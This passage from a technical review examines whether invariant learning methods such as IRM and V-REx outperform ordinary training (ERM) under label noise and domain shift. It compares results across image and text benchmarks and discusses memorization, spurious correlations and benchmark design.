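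The results for all nine methods on PACS are the clearest evidence that success on noisy Colored MNIST does not carry over. The four best methods on Colored MNIST at 25% noise were IRM, IB-IRM, Fishr and V-REx. On PACS with the same amount of noise, they scored 71.0%, 67.8%, 74.5% and 73.5%, and none beat ERM's 74.5%. Fish, CORAL and Mixup all did worse than ERM on Colored MNIST but took the first three places on PACS, with 77.0%, 75.9% and 75.2%. The PACS ranking is almost the reverse of the Colored MNIST ranking, with a rank correlation of about −0.85.

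We can't tell from these results which step failed, because Qiao and Low report no memorization figures for the domain-shift datasets. The omission matters because these networks ran to the last training step and had more opportunity to memorize.

### A weak GroupDRO and a small search

Qiao and Low note that their GroupDRO results on Waterbirds and CelebA are much lower than those of Sagawa and colleagues, and conclude that their own search for settings may be far from complete. Jo and colleagues also got higher GroupDRO scores than Qiao and Low on Waterbirds, by 5.7 points without noise and 11.0 points with 10% noise. Wrong test labels could explain much of the gap with noise, but not the gap without noise.

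*Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) reports that GroupDRO with full group labels reached 83% on Waterbirds and 80% on CelebA, both below Qiao and Low's noise-free scores. GroupDRO's results seem to depend on how people run it.

The same 20 random settings cover the invariant learning methods' options less well than ERM's, because these methods also have a penalty weight to tune. IRM and V-REx might therefore do better with more tuning. Qiao and Low say that ERM might too, and its scores with group labels were already well above those in earlier work. On Colored MNIST, 20 settings were enough to reveal a large advantage for the invariant learning methods.

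### Replications and related experiments

Later experiments by other researchers cover more datasets and avoid some of these problems. None has shown a consistent advantage for IRM or V-REx.

*A Language Anchor-Guided Method for Robust Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) takes most of its baseline scores from Qiao and Low but adds new runs in the same setup on two more datasets. SVIRO has computer-generated pictures of car interiors, with different makes of car as environments. DomainNet has images in six styles, including paintings and quick drawings, and was reduced to 15 classes for these runs. At 25% noise, ERM scored 77.9% on SVIRO and 65.0% on DomainNet, V-REx scored 73.6% and 64.9%, and IRM scored 62.7% and 37.6%. IRM's standard errors were about 15 points, so some of its runs must have failed badly. This looks more like unstable training than a small loss of accuracy from invariance.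 Mixup again beat ERM on both datasets.

Wang, Liu and Plummer (2025), in *Noise-Aware Generalization*, compared ERM and V-REx without adding any noise, on datasets that already contain wrong or ambiguous labels. On VLCS, V-REx scored 84.4% on new environments and ERM 84.6%. On CHAMMI-CP, a set of microscope images of cells with very noisy labels, V-REx scored higher than ERM on new environments (44.8% vs. 42.5%) but lower on familiar ones (74.8% vs. 77.1%). They also found problems with 1,589 of the 2,659 labels in the LabelMe part of VLCS, mostly because the image also shows an object from another class. The 10% and 25% noise rates in the VLCS experiments therefore include only the noise that researchers added.

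In the closest replication, *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization*, Lu and Wang (2025) reran all five methods with 25% noise, a pretrained ResNet-50, 20 settings and three repetitions. They used PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and two medical datasets. One medical dataset has 5,698 photographs of skin lesions, with patients' age groups as environments. The other has 6,600 CT images of organs, with the three viewing directions as environments. The table gives average accuracy (%) on new environments.

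| Dataset | ERM | Mixup | GroupDRO | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 76.7 | 77.9 | 77.0 | 77.1 | 77.5 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 77.2 | 77.3 | 76.4 | 77.6 |
| OfficeHome | 60.7 | 61.1 | 61.4 | 57.6 | 59.8 |
| Skin lesions | 65.9 | 64.7 | 64.3 | 64.6 | 65.3 |
| Organs | 69.3 | 68.3 | 68.7 | 68.8 | 67.3 |

V-REx is slightly ahead of ERM on PACS and VLCS and behind on the other three datasets. IRM is ahead of ERM only on PACS. Most of these differences are small compared with the standard errors for single environments, which are often 1 or 2 points. ERM is the best of the five methods on both medical datasets. Mixup no longer leads consistently, so its earlier lead may depend on the datasets or on how one chooses the settings.

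Improving ordinary training helped much more than adding a penalty. Lu and Wang also ran a partial version of ERM++, which keeps the ERM objective but refines the training procedure. It scored 82.4% on PACS, 66.3% on OfficeHome and 72.8% on the organ images, which is 3.5 to 5.7 points higher than ERM.

Lu and Wang's ERM scores are also higher than Qiao and Low's on all three shared datasets, by 2.2 points on PACS, 5.5 on VLCS and 5.8 on OfficeHome. This may be because Lu and Wang held out part of the training data for validation and say they used early stopping. When they kept training on PACS with 25% noise, the network fitted more and more of the wrong labels while its accuracy on the new environment gradually fell. In another test on PACS, they froze the network and trained small classifiers on features from its different layers. Treating suspicious examples as unlabeled reduced the share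 of wrong labels that the combined classifiers reproduced from 10% to 8%, and raised accuracy on the new environment from 83.2% to 85.2%.

Memorization may well reduce OOD accuracy on real photographs, at least when training runs long enough. Early stopping and better handling of doubtful labels seem to recover some of the lost accuracy, but the IRM and V-REx penalties mostly have not.

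## Memorization in pretrained models

Qiao and Low offer several explanations for why invariant learning methods showed no advantage on photographs and text. The first is that there was little memorization to prevent. A pretrained network needs only brief training on the new task, and augmentation changes an image slightly each time, which makes its exact pixels harder to memorize. They lean toward pretraining as the main reason the methods differ so little, but admit that they don't have enough evidence.

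The explanation fits some of their datasets better than others. On CelebA+, the networks trained on most images about once, and on Waterbirds, early stopping limited memorization. But on PACS, a network trained for 5,000 steps with 16 images per environment would train on every image at least 20 times, and on each photograph almost 50 times. Those networks also trained to the last step, which is probably long enough to memorize a good deal, since Lu and Wang's pretrained networks fit more wrong labels on PACS the longer they trained.

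Wrong labels still harm pretrained models. Wang and colleagues changed 40% of the training labels, with each wrong label depending on the true class, and then fine-tuned ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy for ERM++, the refined version of ordinary training.

| Dataset | Environments | Without added noise | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | familiar | 85.1% | 63.1% |
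| OfficeHome | new | 71.7% | 52.3% |
| TerraIncognita | familiar | 85.9% | 56.1% |
| TerraIncognita | new | 47.5% | 30.6% |

The noise reduced the networks' accuracy by about a quarter on OfficeHome and about a third on TerraIncognita, in both familiar and new environments. It seems mainly to have made the networks worse at recognizing objects and animals. If it had mainly pushed them toward spurious features, accuracy should have dropped more in the new environments.

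### Pretrained networks that fit every wrong label

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) took pretrained networks and trained them until they had memorized the training set. The data were satellite images from five regions (Africa, Asia, America, Europe and Oceania), with five labels for what each image shows, such as a military facility. They paired each region with one label and chose the images so that 90% of the training set followed this pairing, which made region a spurious feature. They then added noise to each label with a probability of 50%. With five classes, the correct label is still the most common one for each kind of image, so a network can learn the task.

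The test images came from a later period and didn't follow the constructed pairing. Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned more than 400 networks of five types, all pretrained on ImageNet, varying their width, learning rate and penalty on weight size. They plotted each network's accuracy on familiar data against its OOD accuracy. In most published comparisons, networks that do better on one also do better on the other.

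Here too, when the labels were clean, networks with higher accuracy on familiar data had higher OOD accuracy, even though they fitted every label and the region was misleading. Among networks that fitted every noisy label, those with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower OOD accuracy. Among networks that had not fitted every noisy label, because of early stopping, stronger regularization or a smaller width, the relation was positive again, though weaker than with clean labels. When region and label were not linked, training on noisy labels produced almost no relation between the two accuracies.

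A simple model, which is not in the paper, shows how noise could reverse the relation. In this model, a network classifies some images by region and the rest by content. Region gives the right answer for 90% of the familiar images but only 20% of the new ones. Content gives the right answer equally often for both, and memorizing wrong labels makes the network worse at using it.

| Accuracy when using content | Share decided by region | Accuracy on familiar data | OOD accuracy |
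|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 94% | 80% |
| 95% | 40% | 93% | 65% |
| 80% | 20% | 82% | 68% |
| 80% | 40% | 84% | 56% |

When content is more reliable than region, relying on region lowers accuracy on both familiar and OOD data. Once memorization has made content less reliable than region, relying on region improves accuracy on familiar data but still lowers OOD accuracy. Choosing a network by its accuracy on familiar data would then tend to favor one that relies on region.

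The pretrained networks in the experiment reached 100% training accuracy on very noisy labels, so pretraining leaves a network fully able to memorize. If pretraining limits memorization in practice, it does so by letting people stop training earlier. The results are also consistent with the idea that memorization and a spurious feature are harmful in combination.

These results don't show how much OOD accuracy a network would gain by memorizing less, because a correlation across networks can change sign without the average changing much. Sanyal and colleagues also did not test IRM or V-REx. A natural follow-up would be to train networks with each method on these satellite images for as long as ERM takes to fit every label. If the penalties kept the networks from fitting many of the wrong labels and OOD accuracy rose, that would be good evidence for noise robustness on real images. If the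 networks fitted all the labels anyway, the theorem by Wald and colleagues would give little reason to expect a benefit.

### A shift against the learned weights

Sanyal and colleagues also prove that a linear classifier can fail on new data when three conditions all hold. They divide the features into signal features, which are enough to classify every example correctly, and nuisance features, which are all the rest. A spurious feature such as region can therefore count as a nuisance feature. In the new data, the signal features are the same but the nuisance features have shifted.

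The first condition is that the classifier is sensitive to nuisance features. It uses k of them, each with a weight between τ and M in size. The second is that the shift works against those weights, lowering features with positive weights and raising features with negative ones. If a is the average size of this movement, weighted by the size of the weights, the shift lowers a typical score by at least kτa. The third condition is that the margins are small, so that an example the classifier puts in the positive class has a score s below kτa. The shift then moves that example to the wrong side with a probability of at least

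1 − exp(−(kτa − s)² / (2k·d²·M²))

where d measures how much the movement of each feature varies around its average.

For example, suppose the classifier gives 100 nuisance features a weight of 0.1 each, and the shift moves each feature by 0.25 in the harmful direction. The score falls by 2.5, so an example with a score of 2 is misclassified. If the classifier used only 60 nuisance features, the score would fall by 1.5 and the example would still be classified correctly.

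Label noise matters mainly through the first condition, because fitting wrong labels puts weight on nuisance features. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for the smallest-weight classifier that fits all the labels. They also relax the third condition, so the error depends on how many examples have small margins.

The second condition is the hardest to justify. Sanyal and colleagues argue that a shift is very unlikely to be exactly perpendicular to the weights and that a slight misalignment is enough. But in their simulation, which used 300 dimensions, the two accuracies were negatively related only when the shift was within about 45 degrees of the most harmful direction. Two random directions in 300 dimensions are typically within a few degrees of perpendicular, so a shift unrelated to the classifier would almost never come close to that range.

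A spurious feature is different because its weight and its shift have a common cause. The classifier gives region a large weight because region predicts the label in training, and accuracy falls when that link disappears. This is probably why the satellite experiment produced a negative relation only when region was linked to the label. The theorem seems more relevant to spurious features that stop predicting the label than to the many small details a network uses to memorize individual images.

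### Whether more data helps

In Qiao and Low's simulation, more training data lowered the minority error even though some labels were wrong. Sanyal and colleagues found that more data lowered OOD accuracy when 20% of the labels were wrong, while accuracy on familiar data improved. With clean labels, more data improved both. The two results are compatible because the simulations tested different kinds of new data.

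| | Qiao and Low | Sanyal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Useful features | 5 invariant, 5 spurious | 1 signal |
| Nuisance features | 3,000 | 299 |
| What changes in the test | the minority group is scored separately | every nuisance feature the classifier uses moves by 0.25 against its weight |
| Effect of more noisy data | minority error falls | OOD accuracy falls |

Qiao and Low's test examples have new nuisance features drawn from the same distribution as in training. The memorized weights randomly raise and lower each score, and these effects mostly cancel out. Sanyal and colleagues shift the nuisance features so that the effects all change the score in the same direction.

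In the simulation by Sanyal and colleagues, the nuisance features have a variance of 0.1 before the shift. If the classifier gives each of 100 nuisance features a weight of 0.1, as in the earlier example, the random interference is typically about 0.3. With 200 features, the interference rises to about 0.45, while the drop caused by the shift doubles from 2.5 to 5. Larger noisy datasets in the simulation contained more wrong labels, and the classifier used more nuisance features to fit them. This did little harm when the interference was random, but a lot when the shift pushed every score the same way. A stronger penalty on the weights raised both accuracies, but larger noisy datasets still gave lower OOD accuracy at every strength tested.

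The linear simulation constructs its shift after training, using the signs of the classifier's own weights, so the shift is close to a worst case. The shift also lowers every score, so it harms only one of the two classes, and raising all the scores by the same amount would undo most of the damage. The satellite experiment varied the networks and training settings rather than the amount of data, so the evidence that more data can hurt comes only from the simulation.

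More noisy data should therefore usually help when the nuisance features keep their distribution, as they roughly do in Waterbirds, where only the mix of birds and backgrounds changes. The benefit is less certain with a new camera or drawing style, which can change thousands of small details at once. Even then, the harm would be large only if those changes were aligned with the weights.

### Features the network already has

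By 2022, some researchers thought that the features were not the main problem. Qiao and Low cite Kirichenko and colleagues, who proposed retraining only the last layer, and Rosenfeld and colleagues (2022), who argued that ERM may already learn features sufficient for OOD generalization. If so, the mistake lies in how the last layer combines the features, and a penalty on the whole network would help little.

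Much larger pretraining datasets have since strengthened the case for relying on existing features. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenCLIP, an open version of the image and text model CLIP, with various methods on PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and DomainNet. OpenCLIP had already learned to match pictures with their captions on 400 million pairs from the web, the LAION-400M dataset.

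They also divided the test images by how well the model matched each one with its class name before any fine-tuning. The table calls these groups "good match" and "poor match". They exclude the few images with very high match scores, and also those with very low scores because many of them had wrong labels. The numbers are average accuracy (%) on new environments.

| Method | All images | Good match | Poor match |
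|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 65.0 | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| Averaging the weights during training | 73.6 | 79.8 | 53.0 |
| MIRO | 75.0 | 81.7 | 52.4 |
| CLIPood | 78.1 | 84.7 | 57.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model worse by 6 points on average, although it helped on TerraIncognita. MIRO and CLIPood, which keep the fine-tuned network close to the pretrained one, did much better than ERM. But even CLIPood introduced 179 new mistakes on the PACS images with a good match, while correcting only 70 of the original model's mistakes.

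CORAL, the only method in the comparison that tries to make features invariant across environments, was slightly worse than ERM in all three columns. Teterwak and colleagues did not test IRM or V-REx, and they used recommended settings without a new search. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about those methods, but it suggests that the main danger in fine-tuning a pretrained model is losing good features. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that naively forcing a pretrained model to be invariant could make it forget useful features it learned from many domains. In image segmentation, where a model labels each part of a picture, the survey *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes a general move from learning features that generalize to preserving the ones a pretrained model already has.

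The older benchmarks may also leave little room for improvement. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports that a linear classifier trained with ERM on features from a large CLIP model reached 98.6% on PACS. Giving the classifier information about the environment didn't improve this score, although it added 1.4 points to the 87.6% reached with a small DINOv2 model. An invariance penalty uses environments differently, but no method could gain more than the remaining 1.4 points over ERM with the large CLIP model.

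Few studies directly compare ERM with IRM or V-REx on large pretrained models. In *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025), IRMv1 beat ERM by 64.7% to 30.9% on Colored MNIST, but scored 75.5% to ERM's 76.7% on PACS and 58.4% to ERM's 57.7% on VLCS. A large gain on Colored MNIST with little difference on the other datasets is the familiar pattern, but these results provide little evidence about the largest models.

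For text, *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites Dranker and colleagues (2021), who found that IRM improved little on ERM at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, write that nobody had adapted IRM, V-REx or similar methods to text generation with LoRA, which is commonly used to fine-tune large language models by training a small number of added weights. It is therefore still largely untested whether the noise robustness of these methods would help such models.

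### Test images in the pretraining data

High scores from web-trained models may also exaggerate how well they handle new kinds of data. If a model has already seen many sketches in pretraining, for example, sketches in the test set aren't a new domain for it. Teterwak and colleagues searched LAION-400M for the images most similar to those in the benchmarks and found some exact duplicates. For PACS, the closest matches resembled the test environment more than the official training environments did.

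Removing copies of test images from the training data would not fully solve this, because the data may also contain other images in the same style. In earlier work, CLIP still generalized well after researchers corrected for the copies. But *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) built training sets of only natural images, and its results suggested that CLIP had succeeded on drawings and other renditions because its training data included that kind of image.

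Wang and colleagues, citing Teterwak and colleagues, attribute the high scores of large multimodal models on VLCS and OfficeHome largely to contamination. The cited evidence does not fully support this claim. Teterwak and colleagues found that a similar image in the pretraining data predicted accuracy only weakly. A much better predictor was how well the model had learned to connect the image with its class name. Contamination clearly exists, but how much it contributes to the high scores is uncertain.

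Memorization is also unlikely to explain why IRM and V-REx did no better than ERM. Qiao and Low pretrained their image networks on ImageNet, which is far smaller than LAION-400M, and every method started from the same network. Test images familiar from pretraining could still hide a difference between the methods by making the task easier for all of them. But Wang and colleagues consider contamination much less of a problem on TerraIncognita, where IRM and V-REx both scored 3.8 points below ERM with 10% label noise.

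## Spurious correlations and training environments in real benchmarks

Qiao and Low suggest two more reasons noise robustness did not help on photographs and text. Spurious features may do less damage in these datasets than in Colored MNIST, which would leave little for an invariance penalty to prevent. Or the training environments may be too similar for the penalty to separate invariant features from spurious ones.

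### Accuracy on the line

Models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually also more accurate on out-of-distribution data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found this pattern when comparing a wide range of models. The tests covered variants of the standard image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images, wildlife photographs and a synthetic task. If spurious features often did serious damage, networks that relied on them heavily would do well on familiar data and badly on out-of-distribution data.

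The relation is close to a straight line on a scale that stretches out the differences near 0% and 100%. The function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. On this scale, a gain from 97% to 98% counts more than six times as much as a gain from 60% to 61%. A set of models follows the line if there is a slope a and a small number ε such that, for every model f,

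|Φ⁻¹(accuracy of f on familiar data) − a · Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy of f)| ≤ ε

A positive a is called accuracy on the line, and a negative a is accuracy on the inverse line.

Many researchers have taken the positive line as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. Qiao and Low arrive at a similar conjecture from their own results. If it is right, IRM and V-REx solve a problem that most datasets don't have. (The line can reverse when networks memorize very noisy labels, as Sanyal and colleagues found.)

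### Benchmarks that do not punish spurious features

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) blame the benchmarks instead. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, they argue that the test data in most benchmarks differ from the training data in ways that leave the spurious features useful, so a network can rely on them without losing accuracy. They call such benchmarks misspecified because their scores can't show whether a method has removed that reliance.

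Stanford HAI's article on this work, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), gives a medical example. A network meant to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays learned to rely on the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. The network will also do well at a second hospital if most patients with collapsed lungs there have chest tubes, but it fails on patients who haven't been treated yet, the ones who need the diagnosis.

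An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), states that for a benchmark to be good, the spurious correlation must either reverse in the new data or have a sufficiently lower signal-to-noise ratio there. The 2025 paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions and concludes that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold.

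A small example, which is not in either paper, shows how much lower the ratio may have to be. Suppose a classifier has one invariant and one spurious feature. In training, each equals the class (+1 or −1) plus independent normal noise with variance 1, so each alone is right 84% of the time. With plenty of data, ERM weights them equally. In the new data, the spurious feature equals m times the class plus noise with the same distribution. ERM's accuracy is then Φ((1+m)/√2), and the invariant feature's accuracy alone is still Φ(1).

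| m in the new data | Spurious feature alone | ERM, using both | Invariant feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 84% | 92% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 86% | 84% |
| 0.41 | 66% | 84% | 84% |
| 0 | 50% | 76% | 84% |
| −1 | 16% | 50% | 84% |

The spurious feature can lose more than half of its signal before ERM would do better without it. On a benchmark where m is 0.5, a method that completely removed the feature would score lower than ERM.

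Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited leading OOD datasets and found that most show accuracy on the line, with only a few passing. They recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change real-world correlations. Stanford HAI reports that the audited image datasets came from DomainBed and WILDS, a collection of benchmarks with real-world shifts. It also reports that the team found spurious correlations were a concern in CivilComments.

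Colored MNIST clearly meets the condition, since the link between color and label reverses in the test environment. Waterbirds and CelebA also meet it when researchers score them by worst-group accuracy. The background always suggests the wrong class for waterbirds on land, and ERM's worst-group accuracy on the plus versions was well below its average accuracy even without label noise. Misspecification therefore can't explain why IRM and V-REx had no clear advantage on those datasets, though it is a better explanation for PACS, VLCS and TerraIncognita.

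Even there, accuracy on the line is weaker evidence of misspecification than it may seem, because models differ in other ways besides how much they use a spurious feature. Suppose that m is 0 in the example above, so the spurious feature is useless in the new data, and that some networks extract the invariant feature better than others. Let t be the strength of the invariant signal, which was 1 before.

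| t | ERM, familiar data | ERM, new data | Invariant feature alone, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 59% | 69% |
| 1 | 92% | 76% | 84% |
| 2 | 99% | 96% | 98% |

These networks show accuracy on the line, yet each would do better on the new data if it ignored the spurious feature. The satellite networks that Sanyal and colleagues trained on clean labels also showed accuracy on the line, even though region was misleading in the new data. Diagnosing a benchmark this way would require comparing models that differ mainly in their use of the spurious feature.

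### Failures that averages hide

Another team led by Salaudeen argued that the line can be a product of averaging. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for subsets of the test data in which networks with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse. Their method, OODSelect, starts by training hundreds or thousands of varied networks on the same data and recording which test examples each one gets right. It then gives each test example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and minimizes

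corr(accuracy on familiar data, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ(S − Σⱼ sⱼ)²

The correlation is computed across networks, and S is the desired number of examples. The second term keeps the total weight close to S, and the optimization tends to produce weights near 0 or 1. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues chose the examples using some of the networks and measured the final correlation on others, so the result does not depend on quirks of the networks used to choose the subset.

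The table gives the largest subset they found in each dataset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. The percentages are calculated from the published counts and differ slightly from the paper's rounded figures. Camelyon consists of microscope images of tissue, which the networks classify as tumor or normal.

| Dataset | New environment | Test examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
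| Chest X-rays | a fifth hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | other demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon | hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | LabelMe | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon | hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| TerraIncognita | location 46 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 for the whole test set and −0.60 for the 55,000 selected images. On TerraIncognita, it was 0.89 for the whole test set and −0.77 for a selected subset of 1,000. In the examples Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues show, the selected images have partly hidden bobcats or come from infrared cameras, while the others show bobcats in daylight at the center of the picture. In random subsets, the correlation stayed strongly positive. Selecting examples with one network architecture and testing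 with another changed the strength of the correlations but not the conclusions.

These results weaken the claim that harmful spurious correlations are rare, though how much depends on the dataset. Wenzel and colleagues (2022) take the opposing view that a correlation is not spurious if it holds in the new data as a whole. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues reply that a correlation such as the one between occupation and gender can hold in both training and test data and still harm the people it doesn't fit. This is a good reason to look beyond averages, but it also means the two teams partly disagree about what to call spurious.

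A negative correlation could also have other causes, such as wrong test labels. In a two-class task, a network with accuracy a agrees with a wrong label with probability 1 − a, so better networks do worse on mislabeled examples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues argue that OODSelect does not simply pick difficult or noisy examples, because the most frequently misclassified examples have a correlation near zero. This does not rule out label errors, because if almost every network gets an example wrong, the few successes may be mostly chance, which would make any correlation weak.

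Label errors are a serious possibility for VLCS. Its test environment was LabelMe, where Wang and colleagues found problems with 1,589 of 2,659 labels. That is about twice the number of images OODSelect picked, so the overlap between the two sets is worth checking. Label errors seem less likely to be the whole explanation for the chest X-rays. Certain pleural conditions were more common in the selected images (68% against 61%), which suggests these images differ medically.

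An average could hide a benefit of invariant learning on these subsets. If a method raised accuracy by 20 points on the 250 selected sketches in PACS, accuracy on all sketches would rise by only 1.3 points, and the average over the four environments by 0.3. On TerraIncognita, the same improvement on the 1,500 selected images would raise the average by 1.2 points. But IRM and V-REx did worse than ERM on TerraIncognita as a whole with 10% noise, so any such gain would have come with larger losses on other images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues have released the subsets, so someone could test the methods on them directly.

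### Gender and hair color in CelebA

A spurious feature does little harm if it is harder to learn than the invariant one. Qiao and Low suggest that this may be true in CelebA, where the invariant feature, blond hair, is a color and may be easier for a network to learn than the spurious feature, gender. In Colored MNIST, the spurious feature is a color and the invariant feature is a shape.

If hair color also needs smaller weights than gender, the condition in Theorem 4.2 fails at every noise rate below 50%. Qiao and Low did not measure which feature is harder to learn, so this is only a possibility.

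The group sizes give another reason to doubt that CelebA resembles Colored MNIST. Predicting "not blond" for men and "blond" for women is correct for only 55% of the training images. The most accurate classifier that uses only gender predicts "not blond" for everyone, since most women in the dataset aren't blond either. Its accuracy is 85%, the same as always predicting the more common label without using the image.

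Gender can still help a network set its confidence, since knowing it lowers the best possible cross-entropy loss from 0.42 to 0.36. The reduction from knowing the color in Colored MNIST is more than four times as large, from 0.69 to 0.42.

Qiao and Low describe CelebA+ as having a strong spurious correlation because they count everyone except blond men as the majority. That gives γ = 99%, but a classifier based only on gender couldn't reach this accuracy because it can't separate blond women from other women. The calculations in their theory assume that the spurious feature alone classifies a fraction γ of the examples correctly, so they don't apply to CelebA. Ordinary networks do have low worst-group accuracy on CelebA, but some of that may be because blond men are rare, rather than because the networks use a shortcut as simple as the color in Colored MNIST.

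### How much the environments differ

In Colored MNIST, γ differs by 10 points between the two training environments. Qiao and Low state that it differs by less than 2% in Waterbirds+ and CelebA+, which they think may be too little for a penalty to use.

The group sizes they publish confirm this for CelebA+ but not for Waterbirds+. Waterbirds+ divides 4,555 majority images evenly between its environments and 240 minority images into 80 and 160. The two values of γ are therefore

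2,277.5 / (2,277.5 + 80) = 96.6%

2,277.5 / (2,277.5 + 160) = 93.4%

The difference is 3.2 points. The same calculation for CelebA+, counting everyone except blond men as the majority, gives 99.4% and 98.9%, a difference of 0.6 points.

Label noise reduces these differences further. If a fraction η of labels flips at random after the environments are formed, the share of recorded labels that agree with the background changes from γ to η + γ(1−2η). The difference between environments is multiplied by 1−2η, so 25% noise reduces the 3.2 points to 1.6. In the standard Colored MNIST, the color follows the flipped label, so the difference stays at 10 points at any noise rate.

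The next table estimates the V-REx penalty for a classifier that uses only the spurious feature, when the labels have no noise. The classifier always assigns its answer a probability of 85% in Colored MNIST and 95% in Waterbirds+. In CelebA+, its predicted probability that a person is blond is the share of blond people among those of the same gender. The penalty is the variance of the two environments' losses, before multiplication by the penalty weight. V-REx has to estimate this variance from small batches, in which the losses also differ by chance. The last column gives the share of the average estimate that comes from the true difference between environments when each batch has 16 images per environment.

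| Dataset | Difference in γ | Difference in loss | Penalty | Share from the true difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 10 points | 0.17 | 0.0075 | 39% |
| Waterbirds+ | 3.2 points | 0.09 | 0.0022 | 15% |
| CelebA+ | 0.6 points | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 1% |

On CelebA+, the penalty would be about 75 times smaller than on Colored MNIST, and almost all of what V-REx measured would be due to chance. These figures, which don't appear in the paper, make Qiao and Low's explanation quite plausible for the plus versions.

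The experimental results fit the explanation less well. With 10% noise, V-REx had its largest lead over ERM on CelebA+, the dataset where the environments differ least, though that lead may be due to chance.

IRM and V-REx still trailed ERM on the plain versions of Waterbirds and CelebA with 10% noise, where the environments cannot be too similar because each group is its own environment. In these versions, ERM samples equally from all four groups, so the background matches the true label in only half of its training examples. This balanced sampling removes the correlation that the penalties are supposed to detect, though ERM can still memorize the few minority images it sees repeatedly.

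### How much data the penalty needs

Environments that differ only slightly might be enough if there is a lot of data. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives a threshold for how many examples are needed. The data has d features, and the label depends only on an unknown k-dimensional combination of them, the invariant part. For the threshold, the paper assumes that the spurious part is the label multiplied by a vector that differs between environments, plus noise.

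They measure the diversity of the environments by how much the average value of a spurious feature, given the invariant part, varies across environments. They call this quantity γ, but here it is δ, to keep it apart from the strength of the spurious correlation. With |E| environments, the critical number of examples per environment is

n* = C₀ · k(d−k) / (|E| · δ²)

where C₀ depends on such things as the noise in the label. With more than 2n* examples, some method can estimate the invariant part with an error that shrinks as n grows. With fewer than n*/2, every method has a substantial error in the worst case. If δ is zero in this setting, no amount of data is enough.

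Because δ is squared, halving the diversity quadruples the number of examples needed. Reducing the difference in γ from 10 points to 3.2, as in Waterbirds+, would require about 10 times as many examples, and reducing it to 0.6, as in CelebA+, would require about 300 times as many. Waterbirds+ has only about 2,400 images per environment, roughly a tenth as many as Colored MNIST.

This comparison is only a rough guide, because the theory assumes linear relations and normally distributed data. The threshold also requires the environments to differ in every spurious direction, which takes at least d−k+1 environments for d−k spurious directions. Two environments are enough for a single spurious direction, which is close to the case of color in Colored MNIST, but the background of a photograph can vary in many ways.

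Even with enough data, finding the invariant part may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct problems that exhaustive search can solve, but any fast method that solved them would also give a fast solution to another problem that they assume is hard. On simulated data, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search. Raising the diversity δ from 0.1 to 0.6 in these simulations increased the share of invariant features that a method identified from 20%, about what guessing would give, to 100%.

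The Colored MNIST experiment varied the total number of training images, with the difference between environments set to 0.4, four times the usual value. The table gives OOD accuracy in percent, with standard deviations over five runs.

| Method | 500 images | 2,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| ERM on grayscale images | 82.0 ± 1.2 | 93.0 ± 0.8 |
| IRM | 72.0 ± 2.2 | 91.0 ± 0.9 |
| ERM | 69.0 ± 2.5 | 90.0 ± 1.2 |

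IRM's lead over ERM shrinks from 3 points to 1 as the data grow, which fits Qiao and Low's view that ERM's problem comes from having too little data. The result less clearly supports the threshold, which implies that IRM should gain an advantage once it has enough examples to find the invariant feature. The experiment also provides little evidence about noise robustness. A grayscale network could not score 93% if a quarter of the test labels were wrong, so this was not the usual noisy version of the dataset.

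Zhou and colleagues also compared low and high diversity on three datasets. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | ERM, low | IRM, low | ERM, high | IRM, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 54 | 61 | 76 | 84 |
| CelebA | 76 | 82 | 89 | 90 |
| Waterbirds | 68 | 74 | 84 | 86 |

IRM is ahead in every comparison, and its 6-point leads on CelebA and Waterbirds are large compared with the variation between runs. These are some of the best results for IRM on photographs, and they conflict with Qiao and Low's noise-free result on Waterbirds+, where IRM was 3 points behind.

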